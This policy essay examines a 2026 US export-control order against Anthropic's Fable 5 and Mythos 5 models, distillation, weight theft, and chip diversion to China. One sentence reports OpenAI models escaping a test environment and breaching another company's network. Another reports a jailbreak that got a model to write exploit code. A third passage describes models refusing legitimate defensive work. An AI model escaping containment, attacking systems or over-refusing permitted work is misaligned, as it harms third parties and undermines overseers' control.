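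The order came by letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for all of them.

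A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the government's concern. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. All eight of the other models Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code.

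If those results are right, the order could not keep that ability from anyone, since a Chinese model already had it. The government had a better argument in the link between the two models, because a more general jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given the public the hacking skills of Mythos 5. Anthropic expected somebody to find such a jailbreak eventually, but it had found no sign of one by the end of June, after thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, outside organisations and two governments.

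Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such evaluations (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and found them extremely strong. A senior official gave Fox Business another reason for the decision, saying that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns had damaged trust (Lawrence, 2026).

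Anthropic and the government were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, but the letters do not establish whether it had.

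Commerce eased the order on 26 June with a second letter. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. The licence requirement for Fable 5 remained in place.

On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes the letter as ending it for exports, re-exports, transfers inside a foreign country and access by foreign nationals in the United States. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

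As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. According to Spencer Fane, the letter does not define a breach and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

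### Other developers, and the lawsuit

No similar order to another model developer has become public. Such letters are private, so one could exist, but an order that forced a company to withdraw a popular model would be hard to hide.

OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model in late June. The administration had requested the limit, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 partners could use the model at first, and the government approved each by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July. A White House official disputed that the government had cleared the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). The official pointed to the ban on mandatory licensing in the executive order of 2 June.

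The official was legally right, because OpenAI had received a request, while Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties. But the order made the request harder to refuse in practice. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

The only known lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company sued in Washington on 23 June, asked the court to cancel the order and called the harm to its business "existential". Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act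 of 2018, among other laws. That Act exempts export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, which is probably one reason Legion focused on the limits of the department's authority.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful, and Commerce can claim the same authority again.

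### The two powers that Commerce cited

The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis.

The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The Act allows an interim control to take the form of a notice to one person, so a letter is acceptable. But the Act first requires an interagency and public notice process to identify such a technology, and four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had completed it (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Commerce had never used this power before, according to an expert cited in Reuters'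 *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Kessler answered only part of the House members' question. He testified that BIS does not always consult other departments on is-informed letters as it does on licence applications, but this leaves open whether Commerce had properly identified the technology.

The second provision, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain it. Reuters saw the letter and reported that Lutnick gave this risk as the reason for the order. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding some factual basis.

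Commerce usually writes "is informed" letters about particular customers or products. The 2025 H20 letter covered that chip and similar ones, and applied to China and other embargoed countries. The order to Anthropic applied to every foreign national, including a Canadian programmer in Toronto and an Irish engineer in San Francisco. Yet the provision it relied on concerns military intelligence in named countries.

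Nationality was a poor test of the risk of diversion, and a burdensome one to apply. Commerce could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer would not identify himself when signing up, so any foreign account carries some risk if Anthropic cannot tell who is behind it. But the same officer could also use an account opened in an American's name, which the letter did not cover.

### When a question to a model counts as an export

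Both powers apply only if the regulations control the model. The EAR cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information required to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had previously claimed authority over model weights and source code, but never over a model as such. The letter also did not identify an item whose development, production or use requires Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

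This objection looks weaker for the weight files, since BIS had already classified certain weights as technology under 4E091. If Anthropic had sent a copy of the weights to a foreign government, few lawyers would have been surprised to see Commerce treat the transfer as an export.

The customers received no copy of the weights. They sent requests through a website or a programming interface, and Anthropic's computers returned answers. Mayer Brown says the letter treats this access as a "release", the EAR's term for letting a foreign person see controlled technology or source code. A user who asks Fable 5 to correct a program sees the corrected program but learns nothing about the weights.

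BIS's own advisory opinions support the opposite view. Mayer Brown cites the cloud opinions of 2009 and 2014 and another from 2011, and reads all three as treating remote use of software as outside the rules when the provider hands over no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the agency's website in June 2026. They do not bind Commerce permanently, but a company that had relied on them for years could reasonably complain about a reversal with 90 minutes' notice.

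Two narrower versions of the claim would be easier to defend. The first is that an answer can contain controlled technology, so sending it abroad may be an export. But this would justify controlling only some answers, since most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. The second is limited to foreign employees who work directly with Anthropic's weights or source code, because the existing rule on showing controlled technology to foreign nationals could apply to them.

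A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would remove part of the doubt. It would extend the Export Control Reform Act to remote access, meaning a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection (Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August.

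Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency arguably already has. The bill would also settle only the question of access, so Commerce would still have to show that a model is an item under US jurisdiction.

BIS chose a safer legal route when it wrote a general rule on remote access in November 2026. As Morrison Foerster explain, that rule requires a licence for chips going to certain data centres, so it regulates the movement of hardware. BIS has no comparable shipment to regulate when an American company runs its model on servers in Virginia.

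Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a temporary classification, in a category called 0Y521, once it has worked out which technical features make a model dangerous. Every developer could then see whether its models were covered. Commerce would still need authority over access if it wanted to restrict more than copies of the weights.

### An order on access compared with a rule on weights

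The June order and the 2025 rule on weights would have treated the same everyday transactions quite differently. The table compares the two for a model large enough to fall under 4E091.

| What the developer wants to do | 4E091, had BIS enforced it | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from a bank in Warsaw | No new requirement | Licence |
| Let a Chinese researcher on its permanent staff in California work on the model | No licence | Licence |
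| Copy the weights to its own data centre in Ireland | No licence if the site is secure | Licence |
| Give the bank in Warsaw a copy of the weights | Licence, probably refused | Licence |

A rule on weights covers a small number of copies whose locations the developer knows, while an order on access covers every user. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and it could not comply without identifying the foreigners among them. An internet address gives a user's rough location but not their citizenship, and even an exact location would not have shown that an engineer in San Francisco was Irish.

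A large advantage of access for a regulator is that the developer can withdraw it. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in an evening and restored them in a day. No government could do that with weights that had already left the company. A developer that controls access can also run classifiers, close accounts and watch for misuse, none of which works on a copy someone else holds.

The two controls are therefore complementary in principle. A weights rule helps keep the model where somebody can still supervise its use, and an access order limits that use. But the June order was a very blunt access order. A requirement to block a class of dangerous answers, or to identify customers who want the riskiest functions, would have affected far fewer people. Anthropic ended up doing something close to blocking those answers.

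The order may also have encouraged customers to look elsewhere. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five Democratic senators wrote that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese open-weight models. They mentioned that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on the Entity List roughly doubled after the order. That is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons and investors are not customers. The senators' reasoning is more persuasive, because a company that has lost its main model overnight has good reason to keep a copy of another that nobody can switch off.

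### Open release

Publishing a model's weights makes them available in every country at once. The EAR generally do not cover published software and technology, and the 2025 rule explicitly exempted open models.

The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by months rather than years. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI used an index combining many benchmarks to estimate that the leading open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In late 2026 the best open models were still some months behind.

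Averages of this kind probably understate the gap in some dangerous skills. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found them furthest behind in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. It also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models. So an open model can be less able than a closed one and still help an attacker more, because the closed model refuses most malicious requests.

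Refusals also drive defenders to open models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network. According to the senators, the breached company had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because American models refused to do much of the work.

Chinese open models are widely used. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open models, found that models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than those from American developers. Download counts are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while a student may download it ten times.

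The US government has mostly responded by encouraging American competition. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for more American open models, and OpenAI released two the next month. Before releasing them, OpenAI trained a version to be as harmful as its engineers could make it, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Such a test is valuable because a developer cannot recall weights after release, but the export rules do not require one.

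A control on model weights could stop an American company from publishing them, if the government was prepared to defend the control against a free speech challenge, but it could do little about Moonshot or DeepSeek. BIS could argue that weights trained on Nvidia chips fall under US rules wherever the training took place, and could threaten American websites that host them. The files would then move to hosts outside the United States, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. American researchers and small companies would lose convenient access, with little effect on Chinese users.

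#### Chinese limits on sending models abroad

Beijing has more power over those developers than Washington does. China's catalogue of restricted technology exports has listed some kinds of AI since 2020, including speech synthesis and systems that recommend content to individual users. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese export rules.

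These measures concern sales of technology and companies. Chinese developers kept publishing weights in 2026, including those of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. Some limit their releases for commercial reasons. Alibaba, for example, has published many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. Open release helps a developer that is behind win users and attention. If Chinese companies catch up, they will have more to lose by giving their best models away, and Beijing may see more reason to stop them.

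### Distillation

A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer collects the answers of a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The method is common and often legitimate, since developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid it.

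DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 reasoning model measured how well other models learn from R1's outputs. The company trained several existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One with 32 billion weights then solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition on the first try. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, in a long reinforcement learning run.

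Anthropic reported the largest known campaigns in February 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month.

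Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples in the R1 experiment, so the campaigns were large enough to matter. They were still small next to a full training run. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total is 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation can improve a model that is already good, but the developer needs the chips to train that model first.

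Nobody outside the companies can say how much the practice contributed to Chinese progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in blaming their competitors' success on copying. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's answers, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained some text written by other companies' models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem too few to explain much unless the company chose them very carefully or had other sources.

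American developers have responded by closing suspicious accounts and checking customers' identities. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they operate. OpenAI shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, which would make better training material. By November 2026 such measures and government action had become a serious problem for Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

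A licence requirement for weights covers hardly any of this, because the weights are not transferred. The 2025 rule's provision on student models would probably have missed the campaigns Anthropic described, since 0.2% of the tokens, or even 2%, is well below its limit of 10% of the training operations. The rule would also have relied on the student model's developer to report its own violation.

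An order restricting access addresses the problem more directly, but would mainly stop honest customers. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names already breaks its supplier's terms, and could also lie about its nationality to evade a ban on foreigners. Requiring developers to verify large customers and share information about suspicious ones looks more promising, because developers see the traffic and 16 million exchanges are easier to notice than a single file. But developers cannot prevent a customer from passing on answers it obtained lawfully, and a student model can learn from any strong open model without permission.

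### Theft of weights

Stealing the weights would give a competitor the whole model, including abilities that its developer blocks or has not released. There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen weights from a leading American company. That is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief would leave few traces and a company would be reluctant to disclose the theft.

Thieves have certainly taken other valuable things from AI companies. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that manages them in large clusters and the network cards that connect them. For a company building its own training machine, that knowledge might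 stay useful longer than a set of weights, which newer models soon overtake.

The defences are improving from a low base. Researchers at RAND concluded in 2024 that the industry could not protect weights against the most capable states without government help. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had adopted more than a hundred security measures, including limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It designed them to stop criminals and other non-state groups, and did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Since then models have become much better at breaking into networks, so an attacker needs fewer skilled people than RAND's researchers assumed.

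The 2025 rule's storage conditions would have done little to prevent theft, because they did not cover the original copy in the United States. To protect that copy, the government would need a domestic security rule, or a condition attached to something the developer wants, such as a federal contract. Prosecutors can already charge thieves under the laws they used against Ding, and an export violation would add another charge.

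Stolen weights lose their advantage as open models catch up. If that takes six months, one successful theft gives the thief roughly a six-month lead, although a thief with the best hacking model could do a great deal of damage in that time. A thief that wants to sell the model to millions of people, or train a successor, also needs a data centre full of chips. If it cannot import the chips, it can try to rent them abroad.

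## How chips and computing time reach Chinese firms through third countries

Chinese firms get access to American AI chips outside the licensing system in three ways. Smugglers divert hardware into China, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms buy chips and run them in other countries, and Chinese firms rent computing time on chips that non-Chinese companies own abroad. Before November 2026, diversion was a crime, a subsidiary's purchase needed a licence, and most rental was legal, though people often describe all three as smuggling or all three as a loophole.

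### What enters China

| Route | What enters China | US legal position before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Chips or whole servers, with the links inside them | Illegal without a licence since October 2022 |
| Purchase by a foreign subsidiary | Answers from a model, or finished weights | Licence required since 17 November 2023 |
| Rental from a non-Chinese owner | Answers from a model, or finished weights | No licence required, with narrow exceptions |

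A chip diverted to China gives the buyer a machine that nobody outside the country can switch off. If the chips stay abroad, only data crosses the border, and there is little of it. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens take up about 59 terabytes at 4 bytes per token, and its weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. On a 10-gigabit-per-second line, the text would take about 13 hours to send out and the weights nine minutes to send back.

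US rules barely restricted the return of trained weights to China. Entry 4E091 might have covered a very large closed model trained on American chips in Malaysia, but BIS never enforced it, and DeepSeek-V3 fell far below its threshold.

Rental was legal because BIS had long held that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, whether the chips were in Virginia or Malaysia. When Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill on remote access, he told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to such access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). But BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train models for Chinese firms to use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

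A developer can also combine these routes. It might train on rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia, then serve the model in China on H20s it bought lawfully or on Huawei's Ascend chips. Counting only the chips inside China would then understate what the developer can do.

### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from indirect evidence. The best-known estimate comes from a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They worked from open sources such as press investigations, so they had to guess how much of the smuggling those sources reveal. That guess accounts for much of the wide range.

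The Financial Times took a narrower approach in July 2025. From sales contracts, company filings and interviews, it concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its rules that spring. It found eight-chip B200 servers selling there for about $500,000. At that price, $1 billion buys 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. Four quarters at that minimum would come to 64,000 chips, well within Grunewald and Fist's range.

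In another estimate, quoted by Reuters in 2026, one unnamed person in the chip supply chain said Chinese firms had bought "hundreds of thousands" of chips through foreign subsidiaries. The estimate was given without a method, and it should not be added to a smuggling total because it counts purchases through subsidiaries.

Many multinational companies handle their invoices in Singapore, so Nvidia's revenue by billing address is a poor guide to how many chips are smuggled through the country. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia booked about 18% of its revenue to customers with billing addresses in Singapore. Some commentators took the excess over Singapore's own needs as a sign of smuggling, but Nvidia says that less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped there.

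### The prosecutions

In November 2026 the US government said it had charged 17 people in six investigations since the start of the second Trump administration, over semiconductors worth "billions of dollars" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed*, 2026). Courts have not yet tested the allegations that account for most of that value.

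In the clearest result so far, a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,000 chips, including some that never arrived. The Wire China reports that prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who pleaded not guilty.

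The department announced the case on the same day that the administration said it would allow H200 sales to China. Many of the smuggled chips were therefore a model that exporters could soon apply for a licence to sell. This makes it harder to argue that those chips caused harm, though it does not excuse the smuggling, because a licensed sale comes with conditions on who may use the chips.

In a much larger case, begun in New York in March 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to send servers assembled in the United States to Chinese buyers through an intermediary company (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the defendants falsified documents and set out dummy servers for inspectors to count. One FBI official referred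 to hundreds of servers, and another to billions of dollars' worth.

Prosecutors added Shuwei Shao to that case on 8 December. They now allege that Liaw, a co-founder of a major American server manufacturer, and Chang, one of its sales managers, worked with Shao to supply the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and customers in China (the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). Liaw is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives.

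| Case | Quantity | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of chips, exported or attempted | Guilty pleas |
| Gong and Yuan, same investigation | Part of the same scheme, prosecutors allege | Not guilty pleas |
| Shipments through Malaysia and Thailand, charged November 2025 | Millions of dollars of chips, prosecutors allege | Arrests |
| Liaw, Chang, Shao and others, New York | $510 million of diverted servers, in a scheme prosecutors value in billions | One awaiting trial, two fugitives |

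The $510 million and the Malaysia and Thailand shipments appear in a letter listing Justice Department allegations, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website. At $500,000 a server, $510 million would buy about 1,000 servers with 8,000 chips in total, roughly four times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

The chips in all these cases together fall far short of Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of 140,000 a year. Either investigators catch only a small part of the trade or the estimate is too high, and the court records are not enough to tell which. The records do show that a single scheme can be big enough to matter to a developer, and a handful of successful ones could supply a large training cluster.

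### What complete racks change

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the idea of large-scale smuggling, partly because of the hardware's size. He said a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody will carry one off in a backpack. He had a point, since a 72-chip GB200 rack also draws 145 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, which few older data centres have. A manufacturer also has far fewer units to track than if it sold the same number of chips in eight-chip servers.

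But weight does little to prevent smuggling if the goods travel as ordinary freight. Prosecutors in New York allege that the scheme used false paperwork to move hundreds of servers, each of which takes several people to lift. Fraud involving whole racks is harder to hide after delivery, but only if an inspector visits the declared data centre, where a missing row of liquid-cooled machines is easy to notice.

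A rack is worth more to a buyer than 72 loose chips because the NVLink switches and copper cables that connect the chips come inside it. The buyer doesn't have to obtain separate switches, whose classification is uncertain when an exporter ships them alone. A buyer of nine eight-chip servers does need separate switches to join them, and the traffic between a model's experts then crosses the slower scale-out network.

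Diverting whole racks matters most for serving models. One diverted rack can run a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with all its experts on chips connected by NVLink, and needs an outside network only to receive questions and send answers. A training run of several thousand chips needs about the same scale-out network whether the chips come in racks or in small servers, and Chinese switches can fill much of that need.

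A control on switches would therefore do little about diverted racks. Restricting repairs might work better. A rack depends on spare trays, switches and cooling parts that fit only its design, and General Prohibition Ten already forbids suppliers to service a rack they know was smuggled.

### Buying through a foreign subsidiary

The October 2022 controls depended on the chips' destination. A Chinese company could not import an H100 without a licence, but its subsidiary in Singapore could generally buy one and keep it there. BIS ended this on 17 November 2023 with the headquarters rule, which requires a licence if the buyer's parent company is Chinese, wherever the chips are going.

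The supplier has to check who owns its immediate customer. A sale to a Malaysian company needs a licence if the company's Singaporean parent belongs to a firm in Shenzhen. If Chinese investors own a minority of a company that is actually run from Singapore, this rule alone does not require a licence. The supplier therefore needs ownership records, which companies in some countries do not have to publish.

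BIS muddled the rule in January 2025. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS had first placed the requirement in § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, beside the controls on supercomputers. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to § 742.6 and made it part of a new worldwide licensing system. Four months later the administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements.

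After that, a supplier reading the regulations found the headquarters requirement inside a system that BIS had promised not to enforce. It could conclude that BIS had dropped the requirement along with the rest, or that a requirement from 2023 was not "new" in 2025, regardless of which section it was now in, and so still applied. The second reading was safer and turned out to be BIS's own. But many companies had a commercial reason to prefer the first, and BIS did not correct them for a year.

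According to a Reuters report cited in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026), an anonymous paper then circulated in Washington, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" for Chinese firms to buy Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips dates from this episode. If it is even roughly right, Chinese firms may have obtained more chips because regulations were misread than through smuggling.

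Nvidia told Reuters that BIS's eventual guidance did not affect it, because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement in a letter. But much of Nvidia's hardware reaches the final customer through server makers and distributors, which had to work out the rule for themselves.

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. According to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered only that rule's newer requirements based on destination. In BIS's view, a supplier that sold restricted chips to a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary in late 2025 without a licence or exception had therefore broken the rules, even if it had honestly misread them. BIS also referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which the law firm sees as a possible sign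 of tougher enforcement.

Yet BIS let "bona fide" operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had. This was practical because shutting down working data centres would have hurt their other customers and annoyed their host governments. But it also let Chinese firms keep much of what they had gained, since chips bought in the year of confusion can be used to train models for as long as BIS leaves the permission in place.

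### Renting somebody else's chips

Chinese firms rent a great deal of computing in Malaysia. Industry estimates in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) suggest that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Ignoring cooling, that half, 700 megawatts, could power about 4,800 GB200 racks with nearly 350,000 chips. The true number of AI chips must be much lower, since data centres also store files, stream video and run shops' websites. Malaysia does not require operators to disclose their end users, so a better figure is hard to get.

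Nvidia itself requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to no more than 49% of the services they sell. This cap does not limit the total amount of Chinese business, because a provider that doubles its other business may double its Chinese business too. It probably stops a partner from working exclusively for one large Chinese customer.

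Several press investigations describe particular deals:

- **Malaysia, training data by suitcase.** The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there. They planned to take home several hundred gigabytes, including the finished model's weights.
- **Indonesia, complete racks.** The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, would use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought them as 32 racks for about $100 million.
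- **Japan.** Tencent gained access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese company, Datasection, according to the Financial Times in December 2025.
- **Malaysia, a much larger plan.** ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working with a company called Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 B200 chips, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026.

The Jakarta racks have nearly three times the 16-bit computing capacity of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. ByteDance's planned system would have about 40 times that cluster's capacity, or more than a quarter of the combined capacity of all the Huawei CloudMatrix systems installed by September 2026. A renter can also use the whole machine, including its NVLink and InfiniBand connections, without anyone exporting a switch to China.

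Of the four cases, only the report on Kuala Lumpur describes a plan to carry the weights back to China, and the newspaper did not name the employer. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest language models in South-East Asia. They presumably brought the trained models back too. But Chinese developers rarely disclose where they trained a model, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the leading ones were trained on rented chips.

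Renting computing power abroad has drawbacks. Chinese law restricts sending personal data out of the country, so a developer may have to do at least part of its training at home. The developer also depends on the foreign owner and, indirectly, on the US government. ByteDance and Alibaba evidently thought the computing power was worth the risk.

### Megaspeed

Investigators have connected Megaspeed with diversion, and its ownership and rental business raise two other questions. The three issues involve different evidence and law.

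Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia. In October 2025 the New York Times, citing more than six current and former officials and other people who spoke anonymously, reported that US officials were investigating the company (*Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties*, 2025). Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products through a Malaysian subsidiary (AllMind AI's *Singapore police probe Nvidia customer Megaspeed over alleged China export violations*). At $500,000 for eight chips, that would be about 32,000 chips.

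The official account comes from a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement does not give the results of the inspection.

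On 23 November 2026 BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS does not say in the rule that a diversion took place. BIS can list a company on the basis of risk, a much lower standard than a criminal court's. Anyone supplying Megaspeed with an item subject to the EAR now needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default.

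The December indictment accuses Shao of using front companies to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. A prosecutor said that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Three people have been charged, but Megaspeed is not a defendant. In an October letter, Sen. Tom Cotton's office (2025) described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, which the senator called a Chinese government-owned cloud company. BIS's listing gives "7Road International" as another name for the Singapore and Thai companies.

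Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and says verifiable evidence does not support the reports about it. It also announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions is also on the list, says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal means to protect its reputation.

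Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had made its own inquiries, visited several Megaspeed sites and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. By then it had stopped selling to the company. Nvidia may have stopped as a precaution while the government investigated, which would be consistent with its statement, but an investor who read only the statement would have been less worried than one who also knew that sales had stopped. A shareholder has since sued over what Nvidia said about Megaspeed. Huang has also said that he sees no evidence of chips being diverted into China, a claim that Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned in a letter to Nvidia (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Queried by Sen. Warren Over Export Control Compliance* (2026)). Hsu's guilty plea makes that claim hard to defend in general, even if no chips were diverted through Megaspeed.

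The seriousness of the case depends on facts that are still in dispute. If all the chips are in Malaysia and Megaspeed has no Chinese parent, its rental business was legal until November 2026. If its ultimate parent is in China, suppliers needed licences even for chips that never left Malaysia. If servers went on to China, somebody committed a crime, regardless of who owns the company.

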